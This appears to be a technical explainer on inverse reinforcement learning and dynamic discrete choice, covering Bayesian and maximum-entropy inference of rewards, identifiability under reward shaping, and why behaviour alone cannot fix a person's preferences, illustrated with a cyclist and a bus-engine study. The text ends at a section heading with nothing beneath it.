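# Inferring preferences and beliefs from behaviour: tests on simulated agents and on people

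## The inference problem and the ways of checking an answer

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out what an agent wants by watching what it does. It infers a goal, written as a numerical score, from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given the score and searches for behaviour that earns a high one. Dynamic discrete choice, the counterpart in econometrics, estimates people's preferences from sequences of their choices, often to forecast how they would respond to an untried government policy.

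The computer scientist Stuart Russell named the problem in 1998. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* (Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2023) restates his formulation. An observer has a record of an agent's behaviour in varied circumstances, and perhaps also a record of what the agent could sense and a model of its surroundings. The observer must find the reward function that the agent is optimising. Ruiz-Serra and Harré treat the reward function as a stand-in for desires, and add that behaviour also depends on beliefs.

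Researchers usually test these methods on simulated agents whose goals they wrote themselves. But the methods are mostly meant for people, and nobody can look up a person's reward function to check the inference.

### A borrowed bicycle

Suppose a woman borrows a worn bicycle. She can repair it this evening or leave it alone, and tomorrow she will ride it to work and then return it. The bicycle's condition is the state, and repairing it and leaving it alone are the actions. Her policy is the rule, possibly random, that she uses to pick an action in each state. Her reward function assigns a number to each state or action according to how much she values it. Suppose an evening of repairs lowers her reward by 2 units and a breakdown on the road lowers it by 10 (these numbers are invented). An unrepaired bicycle breaks down with probability 0.3, and a repaired one never does.

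The breakdown lies in the future, and people often give future rewards less weight. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $p(s'|s,a)$ the probability of arriving in state $s'$, and $V(s')$ the value of the best course of action from there. With γ = 0.9, repairing is worth −2 and leaving the bicycle alone is worth 0.9 × 0.3 × (−10) = −2.7. She should repair it. States, actions, probabilities, rewards and a discount factor together make up a Markov decision process, the standard framework of both literatures. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

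Her choice depends on how likely she thinks a breakdown is, even if she is wrong. If she thinks that an unrepaired bicycle breaks down one time in ten, she values leaving it alone at −0.9 and will leave it, although she minds breakdowns exactly as much as before. She would also leave it if she had the odds right but cared less about tomorrow (γ = 0.5 makes the expected breakdown worth −1.5), or if she hated repairs twice as much. An observer who sees only the unrepaired bicycle can infer her belief about the odds, her concern for tomorrow or her dislike of repairs only by making assumptions about the other two.

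The behavioural model is the observer's assumption about how a reward function and beliefs produce a policy. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) call this mapping the planner in *Human irrationality*. For beliefs, econometricians commonly assume "rational expectations", meaning that the agent's probabilities match the real ones. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a strong assumption and note that it is implicit even in methods where the probabilities are never written down.

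### From values to choices and back

A person who faces the same two options on ten days will not always pick the same one. A model of a perfect optimiser copes badly with this, since it gives probability zero to every inferior action, and a single lapse rules out the reward function that the person really has. Most work therefore uses a softer rule, Boltzmann-rational choice:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}.$$

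Here $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of choosing $a$ in state $s$. Machine-learning researchers call the formula softmax, and econometricians call it the multinomial logit. The rationality parameter β measures how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows its choices approach those of a perfect optimiser. The cyclist's two options differ in value by 0.7, so she repairs the bicycle on about 67% of such evenings with β = 1 and on about 97% with β = 5.

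The inference runs the other way. Say someone picks A over B in 8 of 10 trials. Dividing the two choice probabilities and taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\,(Q_A - Q_B) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39.$$

If β = 1, A is worth 1.39 more than B. If β = 2, A is worth 0.69 more. The person may have a mild preference and choose carefully, or a stronger one and choose carelessly, because the choices can determine only the product of β and the difference in value. More trials would not separate the two, but they would make the estimate of the product more precise. With only ten choices, the standard error of that 1.39 is about 0.79, so a conventional 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 2.9 and includes zero, which would mean no preference.

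Bayesian inference handles both kinds of uncertainty openly. The observer starts from a prior probability for each candidate reward function $R$ and updates it on the observed states and actions $D$:

$$P(R|D) \propto P(R) \prod_i \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s_i,a_i;R))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s_i,a';R))}.$$

$Q^*$ is the value of taking the observed action and acting optimally from then on, if $R$ were the true reward. Ramachandran and Amir introduced the approach in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They assumed that the agent is trying to maximise its total reward, and so is not experimenting, and that its policy stays the same over time. The second assumption lets the observer multiply the probabilities of separate choices. They described the parameter here written β as the observer's degree of confidence in the agent's ability to choose well, so its value depends partly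 on the observer.

An observer of the same ten trials could set β = 1 and consider only three candidates, equally likely at the start: A is better by 1.39, the two are equal, or B is better by 1.39. The sequence of eight As and two Bs has probability 0.0067 under the first candidate, 0.00098 under the second and about 0.0000016 under the third. After normalising, the observer gives 87% to a preference for A, 13% to indifference and almost nothing to a preference for B. An observer who set β = 2 and halved the gaps would reach the same percentages but report a preference half the size.

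Realistic problems have a reward for every state, so there are too many possible reward functions to list. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the posterior has no exact solution outside a few special cases, so researchers approximate it. Ramachandran and Amir used a random walk over reward functions. At each step, their algorithm proposes a small change to the current reward function, checks whether the current best policy is still best, recomputes the policy only if necessary, and accepts or rejects the change according to the posterior. They recommended averaging the accepted samples rather than picking the single most probable reward function, because the posterior typically has several peaks. The choice of prior also matters. They suggested a prior concentrated near zero for problems in which few states matter, and one with its weight at the two extremes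 for problems in which a few states are goals and the rest are not. These choices are fairly harmless in a simulated dungeon, but when the subject is a person, they add assumptions about what that person is like.

### Three readings of the same randomness

The softmax formula is compatible with at least three explanations of why the person chose B twice, and Rawat and Rust's survey shows that researchers in different branches of the literature have adopted different ones.

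The two Bs may have been mistakes, in which case the person wants A every time but sometimes fails to choose it. Bayesian IRL is based on this assumption.

Or the person may have a built-in preference for randomness. Suppose that an agent maximises its expected reward plus a bonus σ times the entropy of its policy, where entropy measures how unpredictable the policy is. For two options, an agent that picks A with probability $q$ maximises

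$$q\,Q_A + (1-q)\,Q_B - \sigma\,[\,q\ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q)\,].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\ln(q/(1-q)) = (Q_A - Q_B)/\sigma$, which is the softmax rule with β = 1/σ. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning uses this objective, originally to keep artificial agents exploring.

In the econometric account, each option carries an additional payoff that varies from day to day and that only the person can see. The person always takes the best option that day, so the choices only look random to the observer. If the hidden payoffs are independent draws from a lopsided bell-shaped distribution called the Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution, with scale σ, the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, and the probability that the person chooses A is again $1/(1+\exp(-(Q_A-Q_B)/\sigma))$.

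Data on a single choice cannot separate these accounts, but they imply different things about the person. Suppose an assistant watches the ten trials, concludes that A is better, and always hands over A from then on. In an example with σ = 1, B is worth 0 and A is worth 1.39. If the two Bs were mistakes, the person was averaging 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11, and the assistant raises that to 1.39. If the person values randomness, the old mixture was worth 1.11 plus an entropy bonus of 0.50, or 1.61, and the assistant lowers that to 1.39. With hidden payoffs the loss is the same, but it comes from overriding good decisions, since B's hidden payoff averaged 1.61 on the days when the person chose it.

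In a sequence of choices the formulas themselves come apart. Rawat and Rust point out that Bayesian IRL calculates the value of today's action as though the person will choose perfectly from tomorrow on, even while it models today's choice as fallible. The other two accounts replace the value of the best future action with a smoothed one,

$$V(s) = \sigma \ln \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma),$$

which counts the later variation as worth having. With A and B as above this comes to ln 5, the same 1.61.

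Rawat and Rust, writing as economists, doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies. They cite a derivation by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay that gives entropy a more plausible psychological meaning, as the cost of acquiring information about the options, but the derivation covers only one-off choices. Real people presumably make mistakes and also have reasons that observers miss, and the balance between the two matters a good deal to anyone who means to act on the inferred reward.

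### How two fields arrived at one formula

The econometric line of work is the older one. Daniel McFadden modelled single choices in the early 1970s, and Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, extended the approach to choices with consequences over time. Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided when to replace engines. The state in the model was the mileage since the last replacement, and Zurcher weighed the price of a new engine against the rising cost of running an old one. Rust's "nested fixed point" algorithm starts with a guess at Zurcher's costs, solves the decision problem for those costs, and calculates how probable his actual decisions would be. It then adjusts the costs to make those decisions more probable, and repeats the process.

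Machine learning researchers came to the problem separately. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised all the reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. Because there are many, they proposed heuristics for choosing the one that most separates the observed policy from the alternatives. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir instead kept a probability distribution over the reward functions. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), applied the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the model of behaviour that reproduces certain averages in the data and assumes as little as possible beyond them. A 2010 refinement properly handled chance events in the environment. Rawat and Rust (the same Rust who wrote the bus-engine study) show that the refined version has the same choice probabilities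 and the same likelihood as dynamic discrete choice with extreme-value payoffs.

The fields still differ in purpose. Economists mainly want to predict behaviour and welfare under changed conditions, while much of IRL aims at machines that act well. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, explained why such machines would have to learn their goals from people. A video game has a score, but most tasks worth automating do not. Their objective is available only indirectly, through the user's intentions, which the user may understand only implicitly.

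### No answer key for people

A synthetic agent is a simulated decision maker whose reward function and way of choosing are set by the experimenter, so inferences about them can be checked against the truth. Chan and colleagues used this to measure how accurate such inferences were. In one of their set-ups, the reward consisted of three quantities with four possible levels each, which makes 64 candidates. They simulated behaviour, computed the posterior over the candidates, and scored it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. A posterior that spread probability evenly would score ln 64, or about 4.16, and one that gave the true candidate a probability of 1 would score 0.

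No such score exists for a human being, and Chan and colleagues explain why asking people does not solve the problem. Suppose an experimenter collects pairs of behaviour and stated reward from volunteers and tests whether a method can predict one from the other. The stated rewards are themselves behaviour, so the experimenter needs a theory of how people produce them. If the cyclist rates repairs as a nuisance of 4 out of 10 and a breakdown as 8, a breakdown is not necessarily twice as bad for her; in the example it is five times as bad. An experimenter with the wrong theory of her answers could find excellent agreement and still be wrong about what she wants.

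Researchers have fallen back on a handful of partial checks.

| Check | What the researcher compares | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery test | The inferred reward with the one programmed into a synthetic agent | The method works if behaviour arises in the simulated way |
| Held-out prediction | Predicted choices with real ones not used in the fitting | The model captures regularities of choice in unchanged conditions |
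| Transfer test | Predictions with behaviour after the environment or incentives change | The inferred reward holds beyond the situation that produced it |
| Assigned goal | The inferred reward with a goal that the experimenter gave to human participants | The method can read a goal that people have taken on |
| Retest | Estimates for the same person on two occasions | The estimate reflects something lasting |
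| Human judges | The method's inferences with those of people who watch the same behaviour | The method reads behaviour as people do |

Researchers have used recovery tests since Bayesian IRL was introduced. Ramachandran and Amir generated random decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, drew the rewards at random, and simulated two agents. One learned by trial and error and stopped somewhat short of the best policy, and the other looked a fixed number of steps ahead. Neither followed the Boltzmann rule that the inference assumed, so the test included a little of the mismatch between assumed and actual behaviour that would occur with any real subject. The Bayesian estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and a learner that acted on them lost less reward. This is good evidence about the algorithm, but it applies to people only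 to the extent that they resemble those two agents.

Researchers can use held-out prediction on anyone because it needs no answer key. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues' method, fitted to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a held-out sample. But a method can predict well with the wrong rewards. In the ten-trial example, β = 1 with a gap of 1.39 and β = 2 with a gap of 0.69 give the same forecast for every future choice between A and B. A model that copied past frequencies and didn't represent rewards at all would also give that forecast.

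Changing the situation is a more demanding check. Suppose the cyclist learns that three in ten unrepaired bicycles break down. If she had underestimated the risk, she will now repair hers, but if she hates repairs or cares little about tomorrow, she still won't. A second change makes her bear the expected loss from a breakdown tonight instead of tomorrow. The cyclist with γ = 0.5 now repairs, because an immediate loss of 3 units outweighs the 2 she loses by repairing. The one who hates repairs still does not, because she would lose 4. It took two well-chosen changes to distinguish explanations that had fitted the same evening equally well. Economists have run the test on real people. Rawat and Rust cite a study by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin in which a model estimated on the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted the change in behaviour of the treated group. Even so, passing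 the test supports a model only for the changes that have been tried.

An experimenter can also create a known answer to check inferences against by giving people a goal, for instance by paying them for each coin they collect in a game. However, participants may not fully adopt that goal. If a participant cares about the coins but also wants to finish early, a method that correctly infers the second preference will be scored as making an error.

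Retesting checks whether a person's estimate stays the same from one session to another. Running the algorithm again, or a related algorithm, on the same data checks only the stability of the computation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) compares the rewards that two related methods inferred for the same participants. Their correlation averaged about 0.75 for 52 people in a pedestrian task and 0.86 for 47 people in a highway task, while repeated runs of a single method correlated at between 0.80 and 0.88. A fair amount of the disagreement between the methods is therefore no greater than the variation between runs of the same method. Only a second session could show whether the same people would yield the same rewards a month later. Even then, a systematic error could go undetected, because someone who misjudges risk in the same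 way every time will have a stable but wrong estimate.

Human judgment is the most readily available standard for checking an inference, because people routinely infer one another's goals. But a human judge cannot observe a person's reward function any more than an algorithm can. If a woman leaves a worn bicycle unrepaired, both may conclude that she is lazy when she actually thought the bicycle would hold up.

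## What behaviour can determine even with unlimited data

Some of the uncertainty about a person's reward function comes from seeing only a limited number of choices. To remove this source of uncertainty, theorists assume that the observer has seen enough behaviour to know the person's policy exactly. They usually also assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$, the discount factor γ and the rationality parameter β. A reward function is identifiable if it is the only one compatible with all of this information. Even under these assumptions, many reward functions fit.

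### Choices give only differences in value

As in the ten-trial example, the ratio of two choice probabilities determines β times the difference in value, so an observer who knows β can work out how much better one action is than another. The observer can't learn the level of the values, because adding 100 to the value of every action in a state doesn't change the choice probabilities. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) count the undetermined numbers in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find but only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves $n$ numbers undetermined, one for each state.

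The observer would know even less about a person who never made mistakes. A perfect optimiser's behaviour shows which action is best, but not by how much, and a constant reward function fits any behaviour because it makes every action optimal. Graded choice probabilities carry information about how much better one action is than another, provided that the softmax rule is right.

The reward function $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi(a|s)$ always fits the policy $\pi$. It makes the smoothed value of every state zero, because the action probabilities sum to 1 and $\ln 1 = 0$. The future is then worth the same whatever the agent does, so applying the softmax rule to the immediate rewards gives back $\pi$.

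For the cyclist of the previous section, who repairs her bicycle on about 67% of evenings when β = 1, this recipe gives −0.40 for repairing, −1.10 for leaving the bicycle alone and 0 for a breakdown. These values imply that she prefers an evening of repairs to a free evening and doesn't mind breaking down on the road. They match her behaviour exactly. But if somebody lends her a bicycle that cannot break, they imply that she will still repair it on about 67% of evenings, while her real preferences imply 12%.

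Cao and colleagues describe the whole set of rewards that fit. Pick any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. There is then exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy and has $v$ as its value function:

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\pi(a|s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s') + v(s).$$

Setting $v$ to zero gives the log-probability reward. Comparing any two members of the set gives a more useful form. If $r$ fits, then so does

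$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

for every function $h$. The alteration lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $h(s)$, so the differences stay put. Machine-learning researchers call this reward shaping and call $h$ the potential. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) states the result in both directions: every reward of this form yields the same policy, and no other reward does. When some situations never arise, there is a further gap. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to very general sets of states and actions, and there the rewards for anything that happens with probability zero are also free.

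### A perfect fit that fails a transfer test

Suppose an agent in state $s$ can take action $a$, which gives a reward of 1 and leads to state X, or action $b$, which gives a reward of 0 and leads to state Y. X and Y are absorbing, meaning the agent never leaves them, and both give a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, $a$ has value 1 and $b$ has value 0. If β = 1, the agent chooses $a$ about 73% of the time.

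We now change the reward using $h(Y) = 10$ and $h = 0$ elsewhere. Action $a$ still gives a reward of 1, while action $b$ gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Each step in Y then earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. An endless stream of −1 discounted at 0.9 is worth −10, so taking $b$ is worth 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0. The action values are still 1 and 0, so no amount of observation can distinguish an agent with this reward from one with the original.

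If $b$ is then changed to lead to X, $a$ is still worth 1 and $b$ is worth 0 under the original reward. Under the altered reward, $b$ is worth 9, because the agent collects the 9 and avoids the negative reward in Y that used to cancel it. An observer who had settled on the altered reward would expect the agent to choose $a$ about 3 times in 10,000 instead of 73 times in 100.

The failure depends on how the observer writes the reward. As Cao and colleagues recount, Ng and co-workers showed in 1999 that shaping is harmless in every environment if the bonus is attached to the whole transition, meaning $s$, the action and $s'$ together. The 9 is then a reward for arriving in Y, and it disappears when $b$ stops leading there. The observer in the example has attached it to $b$ alone. But as long as $b$ always leads to Y, the behaviour doesn't show whether the agent likes doing $b$ or likes arriving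 in Y. Nor can the observer tell whether Y is neutral or a place the agent would give up a lot of reward to leave.

### What makes the answer unique

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by using one action in each state whose reward they already know, which supplies the $n$ missing numbers. In the example, an observer who knows that $a$ gives a reward of 1 and that X and Y give 0 can work out that $b$ gives 0. An observer who wrongly believes that Y gives −1 per step will conclude by the same algebra that $b$ gives 9, and the model will fit just as well. Rawat and Rust therefore call the assumption of a known reward "far from innocuous". They describe a study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serialised fiction, which fixes the reward for quitting at zero. A reader who quits at midnight to sleep presumably gets a different reward from one who quits at noon, but the model will treat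 the difference as a change in how much they liked the chapter.

Another remedy is to restrict the form of the reward, for instance to a weighted sum of a few known features. If there are fewer weights than independent choice probabilities, the behaviour may determine them. Another popular restriction is to make the reward depend only on the state, not on the action. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the condition for such a reward to be unique up to a constant: only a constant potential may change the reward by the same amount for every action. Cao and colleagues express this as a property of the environment. Call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. When the outcome of every action is certain, a state-only reward is unique up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states.

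The restriction can still be false. In the example, an observer who allowed only state rewards would have to attribute the preference for $a$ to the destinations and conclude that X gives about 0.11 more reward per step than Y. If $b$ were rerouted to X, this observer would expect indifference, but the agent would still choose $a$ 73% of the time.

A preference for simple rewards is a weaker restriction. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes priors that favour sparse rewards, in which most entries are zero. Such a prior would rule out the altered reward, which has three non-zero entries where the original has one. But a reward that gives −1 for $b$ and zero elsewhere also fits the behaviour, as does one that gives about −0.11 for each step in Y and zero elsewhere. Both are as sparse as the original, and the second fails the transfer test.

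#### More than one environment

The observer can also watch the agent in a different environment instead of assuming more about the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies are enough to identify the reward up to a constant if the agents share it and their environments are sufficiently different. In the rerouted example, both actions now lead to X, so the difference in their values is the difference in their immediate rewards. The agent's 73% preference for $a$ means that the reward for $a$ is 1 higher than for $b$, which rules out the altered reward. Observing the agent in the transfer test's environment would therefore have prevented the error.

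Two environments are "sufficiently different" if every solution to a certain system of linear equations in their two value functions makes at least one of the functions constant. The two environments in the example don't quite qualify. No action in either leads to $s$, so the observer can't tell how good it is to be in $s$.

The condition can also hold so narrowly that it is of little use. Cao and colleagues warn that estimation errors then make the solution unstable. Suppose the second environment reroutes $b$ to X only one time in a hundred. The original reward still implies that the agent chooses $a$ 73.1% of the time, and the altered reward implies 71.3%. That difference would reach two standard errors only after about 2,400 choices.

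An experimenter who can design the environments can learn much more about an agent's reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish experimental ambiguity, which more environments can remove, from representational ambiguity, such as the choice of zero point and unit, which they consider superficial. If an observer may choose any environment, the number of environments needed to find a reward defined on $d$ states to within an error $\varepsilon$ grows only with the logarithm of $d/\varepsilon$. Laboratory experimenters have some of that freedom, but an observer of someone's working life mostly cannot choose the environments.

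All these results require the reward to stay the same when the environment changes. Programmers can guarantee this for a simulated agent, but people might value an action partly for its setting. Changing the environment would then change the reward too, and there would be no single reward function for the observer to infer.

#### Different horizons

Observing agents with different discount factors can help identify their shared reward, as observing a second environment can. An impatient agent with γ = 0.5 and the altered reward would value $b$ at 9 + 0.5 × (−2) = 8 and choose it almost every time, so one who still prefers $a$ cannot have that reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions for identifying the reward when agents share both a reward and an environment and differ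 only in their discount factors. The observer must know those discount factors.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) simulated agents that shared one reward but differed in patience, with discount factors unknown to the observer. They then tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. In their smallest task, where agents traded the size of a reward against the chance of getting it, two agents were not enough to identify the discount factors. Every pair of discount factors had a unique reward that reproduced both policies exactly, and about 40% of these rewards did poorly on new tasks. With three agents, only the true discount factors reproduced every agent's policy, in that task and in two others. This is expected because each additional agent adds more equations than unknowns, but it is an observation from three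 small simulated tasks, not a theorem. Rawat and Rust's summary, that different horizons identify both rewards and discount factors, is stronger than the evidence.

The method also needs several people who want exactly the same thing. Yao and colleagues suggest, as an example, intensive-care doctors who wean patients off ventilators at different speeds. The faster doctors may be less patient, but they may also weigh the risks differently, which the model doesn't allow for.

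As a deadline approaches, the same person makes choices over a shorter horizon. With one step left, an agent with the altered reward would take $b$, because the bad time in Y would never come. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour up to a known end point can identify a reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same at every step, the observer knows what the final state is worth, and the available actions lead to enough different patterns of visits to states.

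#### Correct beliefs

Every remedy so far works only if the agent knows where its actions lead. Suppose a person has the altered reward, so that she enjoys $b$ and dreads Y. The experimenter reroutes $b$ to X, but she doesn't notice and still chooses $a$ 73% of the time. This second environment was meant to distinguish the two rewards, but an observer who assumes she knows about the change will confidently and wrongly conclude that she has the original one.

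An observer who assumes rational expectations can estimate the transition probabilities from data and treat them as the person's beliefs. Without that assumption, the person's beliefs add an unknown probability for every combination of state, action and next state. An observer who already knows the reward can instead use the person's choices to recover their beliefs.

### Predictions that survive without a unique answer

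Economists often need only a counterfactual prediction, a forecast of behaviour under conditions that have not occurred. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), who found that important classes of counterfactuals are the same under every reward that fits the observed behaviour, while others depend heavily on the assumption used to choose among those rewards.

The shaping formula shows how this can happen. If we add a known payment to some actions and leave the environment unchanged, the payment adds to both $r$ and $r_h$, so the two rewards still differ by a shaping term and still imply the same policy. If the agent in the example is offered 2 units for choosing $b$, both the original and the altered reward imply that it will now choose $b$ 73% of the time. Under both rewards, the offer also raises the smoothed value of being in $s$ by the same amount, from 1.31 to 2.31. The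 two rewards also still imply the same policy if an option is removed, because the shaping relation continues to hold for the remaining options.

The effect of a proportional change, by contrast, depends on which reward is the true one. Doubling the agent's reward from $b$ changes nothing under the original reward, because twice zero is zero, but under the altered reward it adds 9 and makes $b$ much the better choice. So an economist could forecast the response to a fixed subsidy without knowing the true reward, but not the response to a percentage change in an unobserved payoff. Responses to changes in the dynamics are the hardest to forecast, as the rerouting showed. Even then, it may not be necessary to identify the reward fully. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Rolland and colleagues that observing agents in suitably varied environments can guarantee transfer even when the reward is still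 ambiguous.

### When the way of choosing is unknown too

The theorems above take the behavioural model as given. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which can be any rule for turning a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer knows the policy perfectly and must infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

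Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is because a planner can output the observed policy whatever reward function it is given. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Observing the person in more environments does not help, because the policy can already include what they would do in all of them. This ambiguity is worse than the experimental ambiguity that Amin and Singh set out to remove.

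Some compatible pairs are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by fixed habit. In another, they get a reward of 1 for whatever they do in each situation and 0 for anything else, and always take the most rewarding action without looking ahead. The most troubling pair reverses both parts of the sensible one, since a person who maximises $r$ behaves exactly like one who minimises $-r$.

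The mirror image carries over to noisy choice. Replacing β with −β and $r$ with −$r$ in the softmax model changes the sign of every action value, so the product βQ and all the choice probabilities stay the same. In the worked example, the agent who picks $a$ 73% of the time may value it at 1 and tend to choose the better action, or value it at −1 and tend to choose the worse one. Unlike the shaped reward, the mirror image passes the transfer test, because both accounts still predict the same choices if we reroute $b$, change the discount factor and add an action.

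The accounts imply different ways to help. On the mirror-image account, the cyclist enjoys repairs and wants a breakdown but keeps failing to arrange one, so an assistant acting on this account would loosen her brakes. Hedging offers limited protection. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an assistant does, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall. With two options and rewards between −1 and 1, an assistant that always picks the same option could fall short by 2. One that tosses a coin could still fall short by 1 on average, and no other mixture has a better worst case.

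#### Why simplicity does not help

Absurd hypotheses fit the data in every science, and researchers normally dismiss them for being needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that this doesn't work for inferring preferences from behaviour. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

A program can compute the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward, which takes very little extra code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The absurd pairs are within a few lines of that minimum, because a program that already contains the policy needs only to add "and the reward is zero" or "and the reward is 1 for doing this". The mirror-image pair needs only two more minus signs than the original. Counting running time as well as length does not change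 the result, nor does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof requires a "reasonable" programming language, in which steps such as applying a planner or reversing a sign take little code. The condition is needed because program length depends on the language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible pair is written in one character. The condition is hard to object to, although there is no settled definition of a reasonable language.

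They also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complicated than the absurd ones. One reason they give is that describing someone's biases takes many numbers. In a study by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgments of rationality vary between cultures and individuals, and can change when someone hears a good argument, so choosing one judgment takes information that is not in the policy. Their last argument, that thinkers have looked for a simple rule for thousands of years and failed, is suggestive at best. The conjecture matters little, though, because even if the sensible pair were as simple as any, its mirror image would be about equally simple, and the observer would still not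 know whether to mend the brakes or loosen them.

#### How far the argument reaches

In ordinary science, simplicity is not the only way to choose between rival hypotheses, because they eventually predict different things. Compatible pairs never do, because by definition they all generate the same policy. The argument therefore doesn't affect someone who only wants to predict behaviour. An economist's forecast of engine replacements is just as accurate if the maintenance manager is really a minimiser. The argument is a problem for anyone who wants to say that a person is better off, has made a mistake, or would be glad of some help.

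The argument also assumes that behaviour is the only evidence, but Armstrong and Mindermann give a case where the agent's internal calculation could provide more. Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob, who is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his manner that she will lose. These opposite motives produce the same call through different calculations. In the first, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half; in the second, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Someone who could inspect the calculation could tell which motive she had, as long as they knew which internal quantity stood for the cards and which for Bob's behaviour. The labels in a computer program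 might be a reliable guide to this, but a brain has no labels, so the observer would need a theory of what its activity represents before drawing any conclusion about what the person wants.

#### Replies

People attribute preferences to one another and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational and which goals are likely, and they see them as the way to make progress. Even a modest assumption helps. If people choose what they value more often than they choose the opposite, β in the softmax model must be positive, which eliminates the mirror image.

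Assuming that people choose sensibly most of the time does not settle particular cases. A man who buys a lottery ticket every week might enjoy the anticipation, overestimate his chances, or wish he could stop. All three explanations are consistent with that assumption. An observer needs narrower assumptions about gambling or about this man to decide between them, and people are less likely to agree on those.

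A second reply uses tasks in which the reward is known. If a woman playing a game wants coins and mostly collects them, she is not a minimiser, at least in that game. An observer could learn her planner there and use it to interpret her behaviour elsewhere; Shah and colleagues have tried learning planners from data in simulation. The observer must be right that she wants the coins, and even then learns only what her planner does with that reward. A planner that maximises coins and minimises everything else would produce the same behaviour in the game. To exclude it, the observer must assume that she plans in much the same way across tasks, which is plausible for two similar games but much less so for a game and a marriage.

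Most applied work instead restricts the planner to a small family, such as softmax choice with a positive β, perhaps with a parameter for short-sightedness or for a particular way of discounting the future, and estimates the parameters together with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that does this for specific biases. The mirror image and the habit machine do not arise inside such a family, so identification is again an ordinary matter of equations and unknowns, but the family has to include a planner close to the way the person really chooses.

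Research on resource rationality offers a principled way to pick the family. It assumes that people make the best use of limited time and computing power, so many apparent biases become sensible ways to save both. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone can do this in practice. They also object that it would define rationality by the environments in which humans evolved, and so assume that people want roughly what evolution selected for. Couples who use contraception are a fairly clear counterexample to that assumption.

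## What a wrong model of the person does to the inferred goal

Even when only one reward function fits a person's behaviour under the observer's behavioural model, the observer can still infer the wrong reward, because the model may be wrong.

The cyclist thinks that unrepaired bicycles break down one time in ten, when the true rate is three in ten. With β = 1, she therefore repairs hers on about 25% of evenings. An observer knows β, γ and how much she dislikes repairs, and wants to infer how much she dislikes breakdowns. If the observer assumes that she knows the true breakdown rate, the only value that reproduces the 25% is 3.3 units, when the true value is 10. The model fits her behaviour perfectly, and more data would only make the observer more confident in the wrong value.

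Two research groups have studied how wrong a model of the person can be before the inference is worthless. At first sight, only one of them is hopeful.

### A limit on the damage

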